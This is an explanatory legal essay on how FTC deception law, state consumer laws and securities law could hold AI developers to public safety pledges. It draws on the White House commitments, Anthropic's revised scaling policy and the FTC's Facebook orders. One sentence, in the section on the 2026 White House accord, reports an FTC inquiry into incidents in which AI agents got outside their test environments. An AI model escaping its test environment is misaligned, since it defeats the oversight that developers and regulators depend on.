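# Consumer protection and securities law as enforcers of AI companies' public promises

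## How a public promise can become legally binding

In the United States, laws against deceiving consumers and investors apply to what companies say publicly about themselves, including what AI developers say about safety. A safety pledge is a public statement about what a developer does or will do to keep its AI systems safe, such as how it tests its models, who has access to them, and what it will do if one turns out to be dangerous. Most safety pledges are voluntary, and no contract obliges the developer to keep them.

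Consumer protection law and securities law can attach legal consequences to AI companies' public promises. Lawyers have spent decades applying both to corporate statements about privacy, factory labour, pollution and accidents. The main federal enforcers are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the markets in shares and other investments. State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer protection laws.

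### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, senior officials of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed at the White House to eight voluntary commitments. Parts of the text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), are concrete. The companies commit to red-teaming, which means having people attack a model to find its weaknesses, and to using outside experts as well as their own staff. They also agree to limit access to unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to people whose jobs require it, and to publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models. Other parts are much vaguer. For instance, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams".

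Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a blog post written by a lawyer at the US firm soon after the event, argues that the FTC could enforce the pledges as they stood, although most coverage stressed the word "voluntary". The FTC may act against companies that break their promises to consumers, whether a promise appears in a privacy policy, a blog post or a speech. The companies had affirmed the commitments in public, and several had repeated them on their own websites. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the entire list, so OpenAI could hardly argue that the words were the White House's alone.

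The post also cited the FTC's numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two defunct programmes for moving Europeans' data to the United States, and its challenges to false claims of compliance with the advertising industry's own codes. Vague wording would only partly protect a company, because the FTC looks at the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer. Kelley Drye conceded that many of the eight principles were vague or concerned the future, but considered at least the commitments on testing and public reporting immediately actionable.

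The precedents are less similar to cases about AI companies' promises than they look. Many of the Safe Harbor cases concerned companies whose certification had lapsed, which anyone could check against an official list, but no comparable list shows whether a developer's red-teaming was thorough. Most of the FTC's privacy cases also ended in settlements, as the post acknowledges, so judges have rarely ruled on the legal theory behind them.

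### Why a pledge is seldom a contract

A contract needs identifiable parties and consideration, which means that each side gives or promises something in return for what the other gives. Someone who reads on a company's blog that it tests its models has given nothing in return for that assurance, and usually cannot show that the company made it to her. A paying subscriber is in a better position, but her contract is the terms of service, which the company drafted and which often exclude statements made elsewhere.

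Contract law sometimes enforces a promise made to the public. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (England, 1892), the maker of a supposed influenza remedy had advertised £100 to anyone who used it as directed and still fell ill. The court held the company to its offer because the advertisement named a sum, specified exactly what readers had to do to earn it, and referred to money already in the bank. Safety pledges almost never have these features. American courts will also sometimes enforce a promise without consideration if someone foreseeably relied on it and was harmed as a result, but people who read a safety page rarely take such definite action because of it. Even if a reader won, damages would normally be based on her own loss, which would be very small if a skipped safety test never hurt her.

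Deception law can apply to a company's public promise even when there is no contract. The court or agency compares what the company told people with the facts. A developer that falsely claims outside experts test every model has misled its customers, even if it had no duty to have the models tested.

This approach does not by itself force a developer to keep its promise. A developer that claims to test but doesn't can fix the mismatch by starting to test or by dropping the claim, and an enforcer has much less basis for acting against a developer that promises nothing. A consent order, which is a settlement with an agency, can require the developer to keep up a practice for years, with penalties if it doesn't.

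### The legal routes

The table lists the main ways a public promise can become legally binding. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. A registration statement is the document a company files with the SEC before it offers shares to the public.

| Route | Who sues | Whom it protects | What the plaintiff must prove | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
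| Section 5 (deception) | The FTC alone | Consumers | A material statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers; no need to show intent | Orders to stop, often by consent; penalties for breaching an order; refunds in some cases |
| State unfair-practices laws | The state attorney general; in many states private plaintiffs too | Consumers, and in some states businesses | Much the same as Section 5; private plaintiffs usually also need an injury and often reliance | Injunctions, civil penalties, restitution; in many states damages |
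| Securities law: Rule 10b-5, on fraud in buying or selling any security, public or private | The SEC; investors who bought or sold | Investors | A material misstatement and scienter; private investors must add reliance and a resulting loss | Damages; SEC penalties and injunctions |
| Securities law: Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 | Buyers of shares issued under the registration statement | Those buyers | A material misstatement in the registration statement; no need to show the issuer's intent | Damages |
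| Statutes aimed at safety statements, such as California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | The public | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it; reasonable statements in good faith are exempt | Civil penalties |

Materiality, one of the terms in the table, can decide a case. A statement is material if it would matter to a reasonable consumer's or investor's decision. This requirement is a real obstacle to consumer claims about AI safety, because someone choosing a chatbot for homework help might not choose differently on learning that its maker had skipped a test of whether it could help with bioweapons. An investor might well care, since news of the skipped test could drive away customers or lead to lawsuits.

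Puffery is praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, so it cannot be the basis of a legal claim. "We take safety seriously" is a typical example, but the boundary is disputed. Goldman Sachs and its shareholders litigated for more than a decade over similarly general statements.

Reliance means that the plaintiff bought the product or the shares because of the statement. The FTC does not have to prove reliance. Standing is a plaintiff's right to bring a claim, usually because the conduct injured it, and is a threshold problem for advocacy groups that sue AI companies on the public's behalf. Rule 10b-5 requires scienter, which is intent to deceive or recklessness about the truth, so an honest mistake, even a careless one, is not securities fraud under that rule. The same mistake in a registration statement can make the issuer liable under Section 11.

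### Four kinds of pledge

How well any of these routes works depends heavily on the grammar of the pledge.

A statement of present practice is the easiest target. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages last updated in July 2026, that its models are protected by "two-party controls", checks on each user's access and multifactor authentication. An investigator with access to the company's records could find out whether that is true. Elsewhere on the page, Anthropic words its claims more carefully, listing red-teaming, outside evaluation and testing before release as techniques it "may employ". Its lawyers could argue that "may" does not commit the company to using them.

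A promise of future conduct is harder to assess because, when the company makes it, there is no performance to compare it with. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six developers that had signed a White House accord in September agreed in December to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The deadline makes this promise much easier to assess, since each company will either have an auditor by then or not. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing its work, and the companies only "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

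Some promises are conditional and bind only if a particular event occurs. Anthropic made the best-known one in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published framework for assessing and responding to severe risks from its models. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026), the company promised that if a model's capabilities outran its safety controls, it would pause training and deployment until the controls caught up. Outsiders can go years without being able to tell whether a company has kept a promise like this, because the company itself measures the capabilities and judges the controls.

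Aspirations are the weakest basis for a legal claim. OpenAI says its mission is to "build safe and beneficial AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). A court would probably call that statement puffery on its own, but it might count for more beside specific claims about testing, because readers take in the whole page.

One document can contain several kinds of statement. In the 2023 commitments, the pledge to publish reports on new models is a promise of future conduct that an outsider can check, while the heading "Work toward information sharing" is close to an aspiration.

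### When a broken promise is a false statement

A promise counts as a false statement only if something about it was untrue when the company made it. A company that promises an audit in good faith and then runs out of money has broken its promise without lying.

A promise can create legal liability if the speaker was insincere, because making a promise implies an intention to keep it. The classic case is the English decision *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885). Directors had raised a loan by telling investors that the money would improve the business, when they wanted it to pay pressing debts. One of the judges remarked that what someone intends is a matter of fact, just like "the state of his digestion". American courts apply the same rule. A developer that announces an outside audit after its executives have privately decided against one has therefore misstated a fact about its present intention.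 Breaking the promise seldom proves insincerity by itself, so the evidence tends to be emails, budgets and board minutes. The FTC has an easier task, since it need not show intent. It can often treat a promise such as "we will not share your data" as a continuing claim about how the company behaves, which becomes false when the behaviour changes.

The other way is to drop a promise but keep advertising it. If a company leaves a safety page online after abandoning the practice it describes, the page misleads new readers, even if the company was sincere when it published the page.

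The law is hard to apply when a company honestly changes its mind, and Anthropic's pause promise is a fair example. In February 2026 the company published a new version of its policy without the promise. Tech Newsday reports that a more flexible "Frontier Safety Roadmap" replaced it and let the company decide whether to continue development. In an interview quoted by Futurism, chief science officer Jared Kaplan said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If Anthropic meant the promise in 2023 and announced the change as soon as it had decided on it, it is difficult to identify a false statement.

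The best argument on the other side is that some people had already acted on the old promise. The FTC accepted a version of this argument in a 2004 privacy case. It charged Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course, with collecting customers' details under a promise not to rent them out, then rewriting the policy and applying the new terms to details it already held. The parallel with Anthropic's pause promise is imperfect. Gateway's customers could not take their data back, whereas a customer who chose Anthropic for its promise can cancel, and the members of the public whom the promise was supposed to protect were never customers. Anthropic also describes the policy as designed to evolve, which makes it harder to claim that anyone could take the pause as permanent. If executives settled on the change months before they published it, a plaintiff would probably do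 better to argue that the old promise misled readers in the meantime.

### What became of the 2023 commitments

Eight more companies signed the White House commitments in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the commitments were not changed when President Biden's successor repealed his executive order on AI, which was no longer in force by early 2025. In March 2025, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Anthropic had deleted the commitments from its site. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company still intended to honour them. His reply may matter more legally than the deletion, because it is a new public statement of the company's intention.

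Wang and colleagues also tried to assess whether the companies had kept their promises. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, not that the company had broken it. Only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish anything, and some have good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights. The FTC could use the scores to decide where to investigate, then demand the internal records that the researchers lacked.

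A claim based on the White House commitments would also have to deal with two clauses in their text. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a developer that only matched its rivals could say that its model wasn't covered. According to Wang and colleagues, the September 2023 version instead compared each new model with the company's own best. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so a developer might argue that the pledges on severe risks have lapsed, though a state law about catastrophic risk hardly covers the pledges on watermarking or bias.

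In September 2026, the White House obtained a new set of commitments from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball describes the accord, which came with no enforcement mechanism, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors, but did not name the FTC. Within days, Zweifel-Keegan echoed Kelley Drye's argument in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, writing that the FTC can act if the companies fail to live up to the accord.

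It is unclear whether the FTC would act. It has opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Zweifel-Keegan's list of the subjects under investigation includes safety controls on AI agents, the handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents got outside their test environments, but neither set of White House pledges. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House task force on AI and, according to Stan, attended the meeting that produced the December deadlines. He would have a large say in any decision to enforce them.

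## Facebook's privacy promises and the FTC orders

The FTC's dispute with Facebook, now Meta, is probably the fullest example of an American agency trying to hold a company to its public promises. It began with charges in November 2011, led to a $5 billion penalty in 2019, and was still in court in November 2026. The promises were about privacy, but the FTC would apply the same test for deception to a safety pledge.

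### The FTC's test for deception

Section 5 bans deceptive practices without defining them. The FTC still uses the definition it gave Congress in a letter, its Policy Statement on Deception (FTC, 1983). Under that definition, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material to what the consumer chooses or does.

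The FTC does not have to find anyone who was actually misled, because a claim only has to be "likely to mislead." In *FTC v. Freecom*, the Tenth Circuit (2005), a federal appeals court, explained why the agency need not prove intent or reliance either. The sellers had told customers that a small vending machine would earn about $80 a month, while their own market surveyor put the average in the low thirties. The court said that Section 5 exists to protect the public rather than to punish, and that the FTC could never act before the harm if it had to show that customers had relied on the claim or lost money. The power to act before harm matters for AI safety because many pledges concern disasters that have not happened.

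The FTC judges a claim by the overall impression it gives, so accurate fine print may not correct a false headline. A claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If a company addresses a specialist audience, the FTC takes that audience's knowledge into account, as with drug advertisements aimed at doctors. It would therefore read a technical report for AI researchers differently from a page for people choosing a chatbot.

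The FTC presumes that express claims are material, meaning that they matter to consumers, because a business is unlikely to make a claim its customers don't care about. It also presumes that claims are material if they significantly involve health or safety. These presumptions would help in a case about bioweapons testing, since a customer who wants homework help may not care about it. But a company can rebut them with evidence, and the safety case cited in the FTC's policy statement concerned tyres, which endanger the people who buy them. A developer could argue that risks to strangers should be treated differently.

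Two points in the policy statement's footnotes may be just as useful to an enforcer. An objective claim usually implies that the company has grounds for it, so a claim without a reasonable basis is deceptive. A developer that announces that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon should have tested it first. The FTC also generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, so "We believe this model is safe" may count for more coming from the model's developer than from a reviewer. Ordinary puffery is exempt, though the FTC once refused to accept "electronic miracle" as puffery for a television antenna.

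### What Facebook promised and what it did

The FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc* (2012) contains eight counts, most of which compare what Facebook promised with what it did. In the first, Facebook told users they could "control who can see your profile and personal information" and offered settings such as "Only Friends". The FTC alleged that, in many instances, the apps those friends used could still collect the user's birthday, hometown, photos and relationship status. Facebook had a separate page for restricting friends' apps, but it described the link as covering "applications you use on Facebook", so people who used no apps had no reason to click on it.

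The sixth count concerns the claim most like a safety pledge. For several months in 2009, Facebook awarded a "Verified Apps" badge to about 254 applications, whose developers paid $375 each, or $175 for students and nonprofits. It told users that these apps had "passed a detailed Facebook review". According to the complaint, Facebook checked the security of these apps no more than it checked any other app's. An AI developer that advertised a model as "independently tested" when the outside firm had done nothing would be in much the same position. The case would be harder if the firm had run a few weak tests, because the FTC would have to show what consumers understood "tested" to mean.

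The eighth count shows how claiming to follow someone else's code can add to a company's liability. Facebook had said that it complied with Safe Harbor. Unlike the companies whose certification had lapsed, Facebook was properly certified, but the FTC used the conduct in the other counts to charge it with failing to follow the Safe Harbor principles. A developer that says it complies with an outside safety standard takes a similar risk if the standard is definite enough to breach.

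### Changing the terms afterwards

In December 2009, Facebook made public some information that users had been able to hide, including their friend lists and the pages they followed. The change overrode users' existing privacy choices. About 586,000 users had blocked their friends' apps from seeing any of their profile information, and they could no longer keep all of it private.

The FTC charged Facebook's change to its privacy promises as unfair as well as deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The third count alleged that Facebook had "materially changed its promises" and applied the change to information it already held, without users' informed consent. The alleged injuries included revealing people's political views to prospective employers.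 On this theory, a company can break the law even if it was sincere when it made the promise and announced the change openly.

The FTC had used the same theory in 2004 against Gateway Learning. To settle, the company gave up the $4,608 it had earned by renting out customers' details and agreed to get their consent before applying any future material change in its privacy policy to data it had already collected. In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to allow new uses of customers' data could be unfair or deceptive.

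Both cases concerned something customers had already handed over. The theory would clearly apply to a developer that collected conversations after promising not to train on them, then trained on them. It might also apply to one that persuaded small businesses to build products on its model by promising to maintain certain safeguards, then removed them once switching had become expensive. But most revisions to safety frameworks change how a developer will handle models it has not yet built. The FTC would have to argue that a somewhat higher risk of catastrophe is itself a likely substantial injury, and nobody has a good way to measure how much a particular revision adds to that risk.

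### The 2012 order and its penalties

Facebook settled without admitting the charges. The twenty-year consent order barred it from misrepresenting the privacy or security of users' information. Facebook also had to get users' express consent before sharing their information more widely than their privacy settings allowed, run a comprehensive privacy programme, and hire an independent assessor to report on it every two years. One commissioner, J. Thomas Rosch, dissented, concerned that the order might not "unequivocally cover all representations made in the Facebook environment" (FTC, 2012).

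Facebook paid no penalty, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can obtain an order, and a company that breaches it becomes liable for civil penalties. The FTC set the maximum at $53,088 per violation in January 2025, and each day of a continuing failure to comply counts as a separate violation. Congress allows penalties for some first offences, such as breaches of the rule on children's online data, but no FTC rule of that kind covers statements about AI safety.

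The maximum penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Suppose a developer already under an order leaves a false claim about its testing online for a year. The maximum is about $19 million if the court counts each day as one violation, but about $531 billion if it counts each of ten million misled users. No court would award the larger sum, since judges also weigh the harm, the company's good faith and its ability to pay. Still, the uncertainty gives the FTC some bargaining power.

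The FTC could once also get money through Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it go straight to court for an injunction. Lower courts allowed it to seek refunds at the same time. In *Freecom*, it was prepared to claim $147 million based on the sellers' sales. The Supreme Court ended this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), when it unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not authorise monetary awards. In that case, the FTC had won about $1.27 billion from a payday lender in the lower courts.

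The FTC then asked Congress to restore the power. TechFreedom's *Letter to Sens Cantwell and Wicker re 13b Reform* (2021) opposed the request as drafted, arguing that the shortcut had lowered the standard of proof. The agency can still seek refunds for deception, but the process is slower because it must first win an administrative case and then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Under either process, there would be little to refund to users of a free chatbot.

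A developer that makes its first false safety claim therefore likely faces an order from the FTC and some legal fees. States have more freedom. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over its statements about privacy, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*.

### What the assessors missed

Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as its assessor. In 2017, PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls had operated effectively throughout the previous two years. During that period, in December 2015, the *Guardian* had reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was using data harvested from Facebook profiles.

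The data came from a personality quiz app that roughly 270,000 people installed. Because Facebook let apps collect information about users' friends, the app's developer obtained data on far more people and passed it on. According to Free Press' *Facebook's FTC Settlement Falls Short of the Oversight Needed to Stop Abuses* (2019), the consultancy obtained data on as many as 87 million users. The FTC had described essentially the same route in its first count.

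Two studies help explain how a company could receive a favourable report despite a failure of this size. In a 2016 article on the FTC's privacy assessments, the law professor Chris Hoofnagle pointed out that an assessment is weaker than an audit because the company can define the standard it is measured against. The privacy lawyer Megan Gray reached similar conclusions in a 2018 paper and found that assessors often relied on statements by the company's management. An assessor working this way can truthfully report that the company follows its procedures even if those procedures ignore the main danger.

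The privacy group EPIC had asked the FTC to require that Facebook's privacy reports be public, according to EPIC's *FTC Facebook Settlement*, but the public got only redacted versions. This secrecy made the problem worse because outside experts had little chance to notice what PwC had left out.

### The 2019 settlement

After press reports in March 2018 turned the affair into a scandal, the FTC investigated for sixteen months and referred the case to the Justice Department. Investors also sued Facebook over risk disclosures that presented data misuse as only a possibility. In its complaint, the Justice Department alleged that tens of millions of Americans had relied on deceptive privacy settings. It argued that Facebook should have known it was breaching the FTC's order, because "the very same conduct" had led to that order. Some developers had kept access to data about users' friends until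 June 2018. The department also alleged that Facebook's privacy programme was inadequate, but the repeated misrepresentation was surely easier to prove.

Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue in 2018. The largest earlier penalty for breaching an FTC privacy order was the $22.5 million that Google paid in 2012. The FTC (2019) also announced a "modified corporate structure", which the new order, in force from 2020, set out in detail:

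- An independent committee of the board oversees privacy. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the company's votes, cannot dismiss its members on his own.
- Zuckerberg and designated compliance officers must each certify that the company is complying. False certifications can bring civil and criminal penalties, as ProgramBusiness' *Facebook Agrees to Pay $5 Billion in FTC Settlement* (2019) noted.
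- The assessor must gather its own facts and do its own sampling and testing, without relying mainly on what management says. It reports to the board committee, and the FTC can approve or remove it.
- Facebook must review the privacy risks of new or modified products before launch and keep a record of its decisions.

The rules for the assessor address Gray's criticism almost directly. Certification deals with a different weakness, because an executive who has to sign a statement every quarter has a personal reason to find out whether it is true and cannot easily claim ignorance later.

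The commissioners approved the settlement three to two. Rohit Chopra dissented, arguing that it did not change Facebook's business model or financial incentives, since the company could collect as much data as before if it documented its reasoning. He also objected that the settlement shielded executives from liability. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, who also dissented, thought the penalty was too small and would have taken both Facebook and Zuckerberg to court.

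The majority replied that the FTC had obtained more than it was likely to win at trial, and years sooner. This reply has some force, because a judge might have set a much lower penalty and would have been unlikely to redesign the company's board. But the majority took the FTC's limited powers as given, while the dissenters asked whether the order would change Facebook's behavior. The judge who approved the settlement in 2020 found that it went far enough. He also warned of a harsher penalty if the violations continued, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Facebook, Inc* (2025).

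### The attempt to tighten the order

Unlike PwC's reports, the stronger assessor's report gave the FTC something to act on. In May 2023, the agency cited it when proposing to rewrite the 2020 order. IAPP's *FTC moves to ban Meta from profiting off data of users* quotes the FTC's statement that the assessor had identified "several gaps and weaknesses" that "pose substantial risks to the public". The FTC also alleged that Meta had let app developers keep access to users' data after promising to cut it off, and had misled parents about whom their children could contact through Messenger Kids. Meta disputes the allegations.

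The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. It also wanted to stop the company launching products until the assessor had approved its privacy programme, according to Axios' *The FTC wants to ban Meta from monetizing youth data* (2023). All three sitting commissioners voted to start the process, although one, Alvaro Bedoya, had "concerns about whether such a nexus exists" between the alleged violations and the ban on using minors' data, according to Fox Business' *Meta faces blanket FTC ban over use of minors' data*.

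The procedure was controversial too. In *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*, Kelley Drye complained that the FTC was reopening its own order instead of taking the alleged breach to federal court. A lawsuit could have led to another penalty, but the FTC would have had to prove the breach to a judge. By reopening the order, it could decide on new restrictions itself, with an appeals court reviewing them afterwards.

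Meta has fought the proposal in two lawsuits. In one, it raised five constitutional objections, including that Congress had unlawfully limited the president's power to dismiss the FTC's commissioners and that the proceeding denied Meta a jury. In a January 2024 brief, the FTC (2024) argued that Meta had waived these claims and that *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision, settled the dismissal question. That March, the D.C. Circuit (2024) refused to halt the proceeding because it thought none of the five objections was likely to succeed. A judge paused the suit in June 2025 so that other courts could rule on the FTC's structure first.

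Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* reports that on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that presidents may dismiss members of independent agencies at will. Meta was therefore right about the limit on dismissing commissioners, but that may not get the proceeding thrown out, because the FTC had also argued that Meta must show that the limit harmed it. The president can now remove any commissioner. For AI developers, the more important consequence may be that a president who opposes a case against one of them can replace the people bringing it.

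Meta's other suit is about who can change the settlement. In 2019 the government filed a five-page proposed court order that Facebook had agreed to, with the detailed FTC order attached. The district court approved it in April 2020. Meta argues that the attachment is part of the court's order, so the FTC cannot change it alone. The district court disagreed, but in May 2025 the D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling and sent the case back, without deciding whether the FTC's proposed changes were lawful.

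The government responded to Meta's renewed motion by saying that Meta knew when it settled that the FTC could modify its own orders, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). At a hearing on 12 November 2026, Meta's lawyer told the judge that the court had exclusive jurisdiction, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. More than three years after the FTC proposed its changes, the parties are still arguing about whether the agency may consider them.

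Whoever controls an order can tighten or loosen it. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reported that in September 2026 a judge refused to approve a settlement that would have cancelled TikTok's earlier consent decree with the FTC. A court order gives the company some protection against a stricter FTC and the public some protection against a more lenient one.

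### What an AI safety order could copy

An order has to be specific enough for a judge to tell whether the company has obeyed it. The leading case is *LabMD v. FTC*, which the Eleventh Circuit decided in 2018. An employee of LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Georgia, had installed file-sharing software that exposed a file on about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the company to adopt a "reasonably designed" data security programme.

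The court threw the order out. It imagined a later hearing in which the FTC's expert testified that a reasonable programme needed a particular safeguard and LabMD's expert testified that it did not. The judge would have no basis in the order for choosing between them, and a court cannot punish a company for disobeying an instruction that vague. The FTC has since written more detailed data security orders, with requirements such as encryption and yearly testing.

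A company that signs a consent order normally gives up its right to appeal, so it could not get the order struck down as LabMD did. But the FTC would face the same difficulty when it tried to enforce a vague clause. The table applies this to the main parts of the Facebook orders, including the pause the FTC proposed in 2023.

| Facebook provision | AI safety counterpart | Could a judge tell whether the company complied? |
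|---|---|---|
| No misrepresentations about privacy | No misrepresentations about tests, security or outside review | Yes, from the company's records |
| Independent board committee | A board committee for safety that the chief executive cannot dismiss | Yes |
| Certification by executives | A signed statement that the company ran every test it had promised | Yes, if the tests are named |
| Assessor that does its own testing | An outside firm with access to models, logs and staff | Partly: it could confirm that tests took place, but has no agreed standard for whether they were adequate |
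| Comprehensive privacy programme | A "reasonable" safety programme | Probably not, after *LabMD* |
| Proposed pause on new products | No release until the assessor approves the safeguards | Only with an agreed threshold for acceptable risk |

The pause is the closest parallel in the Facebook case to a promise to stop developing a model until its safeguards are adequate. But an AI assessor would have a harder job than a privacy assessor, who can test whether an app receives data that a user has restricted. The AI assessor would have to judge whether a model's safeguards would hold against attackers who have not yet tried, and experts disagree about how to do that and how much risk to accept.

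Bedoya's doubt about the 2023 proposal would also apply to an order against an AI developer. An order that the FTC imposes must be reasonably related to the violation. If a developer lied about using outside testers, the FTC could readily require outside testing and honest reports about it. The FTC would struggle to justify controlling which models the developer may train, unless the developer agreed to that in a settlement.

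The FTC could avoid some of the vagueness by using the developer's own safety framework as the standard, but the company would then again be choosing the measure of its own conduct, which is the weakness Hoofnagle identified. This would also favour developers with undemanding frameworks. The agency could make it harder for a developer to weaken its framework later by fixing the version in force on the day of the order and requiring notice before any change. It would then need a way to update the tests, because an evaluation that is demanding for one generation of models can be useless for the next.

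## What the FTC and SEC have punished AI companies for saying

The FTC and SEC have both acted against companies for false claims about AI products, but neither appears to have brought a case over a developer's promises about severe AI risks. The product cases are therefore the best available guide to how the agencies would treat a safety pledge.

### The FTC's cases

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the FTC charged the company, alleging that it had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its output. An objective claim needs a reasonable basis, so the lack of testing was enough, and the FTC did not have to prove that the chatbot gave bad legal advice. The order became final in early 2025. It stops DoNotPay from advertising, without evidence, that a product performs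 like a human professional, and requires the company to pay customers $193,000, according to the FTC's letters to people who had commented on the settlement.

The case against Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools, was closer to a safety case. Evolv had advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons and were more accurate than metal detectors, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*. At one school, the scanners missed a knife that a student then used in a stabbing. After staff made the scanners more sensitive, the false alarm rate reached 50%, the news site PYMNTS reported. The November 2024 settlement imposed no fine, but it let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Those contracts generally lasted several years, the FTC noted, so cancellations could be expensive for Evolv. The same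 remedy could suit businesses that bought access to an AI model because of false claims about its safeguards.

IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias and had been trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the training images showed only about 100,000 people, and noted that the software was not among the top hundred in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it 53% accurate on general writing. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) explains that the underlying model was trained mainly on academic texts, although Workado had said that the training data also included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Neither company paid anything, but both now need evidence for such claims.

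The FTC has continued to bring these cases under President Trump. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two smaller firms to pay a total of $930,000. They had sold advertisers an "Active Listening" service by falsely claiming that it used conversations picked up by people's phones and other devices to choose whom to target. DiResta reports that the service used no voice data and consisted of email lists bought from data brokers and resold at a markup. Two cases about promised earnings from AI software involved larger sums. FBA Machine agreed to a $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended because it could not pay, and the proposed order against Air AI includes an $18 million judgment.

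### The Rytr reversal

Rytr sold an AI writing tool whose uses included generating customer reviews. In 2024, the FTC alleged that Rytr had given its users the means to deceive people and that the review feature was unfair because it could generate many reviews without regard for accuracy. Rytr agreed to an order barring it from offering any service dedicated to writing reviews or advertised for that purpose. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, warned in dissent that the FTC risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle".

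In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December, with Ferguson as chair, the FTC cancelled the Rytr order. It said the complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive reviews itself, that the tool was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr had reason to know its customers would use it to break the law.

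The original case was about what customers might do with the product, not anything Rytr had promised. A similar theory might have applied to a developer whose model helped criminals, even if the developer had made no safety pledge. The FTC has now rejected that theory, but a developer's false statement about its own testing would still be ordinary deception.

The reversal also shows that a consent order may not last its full twenty-year term. A developer that accepted a safety order under one president could ask the next president's FTC to cancel it. After an April 2026 Senate hearing, Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing* listed "potential consent decree reform" among the developments to watch.

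### The SEC's cases

Securities lawyers use the term "AI washing" for exaggerating a company's use of AI to attract investors or clients. The table lists the SEC's best-known cases.

| Company | Claim | What the SEC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had no such system, and kept making the claim after admitting this to SEC examiners in 2021 | $225,000 penalty, March 2024 |
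| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not substantiate the claim | $175,000 penalty, March 2024 |
| Presto Automation, a listed restaurant technology company | Its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help, and the first systems used another company's technology | Order to stop violations, no penalty, January 2025 |
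| Nate, a private company with a shopping app | Its AI completed online purchases automatically | Contractors made the purchases by hand | SEC lawsuit and criminal charges against the founder, April 2025 |

The Nate case matters most for AI developers because the company's shares never traded on a public market. Its founder had raised more than $42 million from private investors, and the SEC sued him under Rule 10b-5, which also covers private sales. The SEC had brought a similar case in 2024 against the founder of Joonko, a private recruitment start-up. A developer that lies about its safety testing while raising private money therefore runs the same risk if the lie would matter to investors and the SEC can prove scienter.

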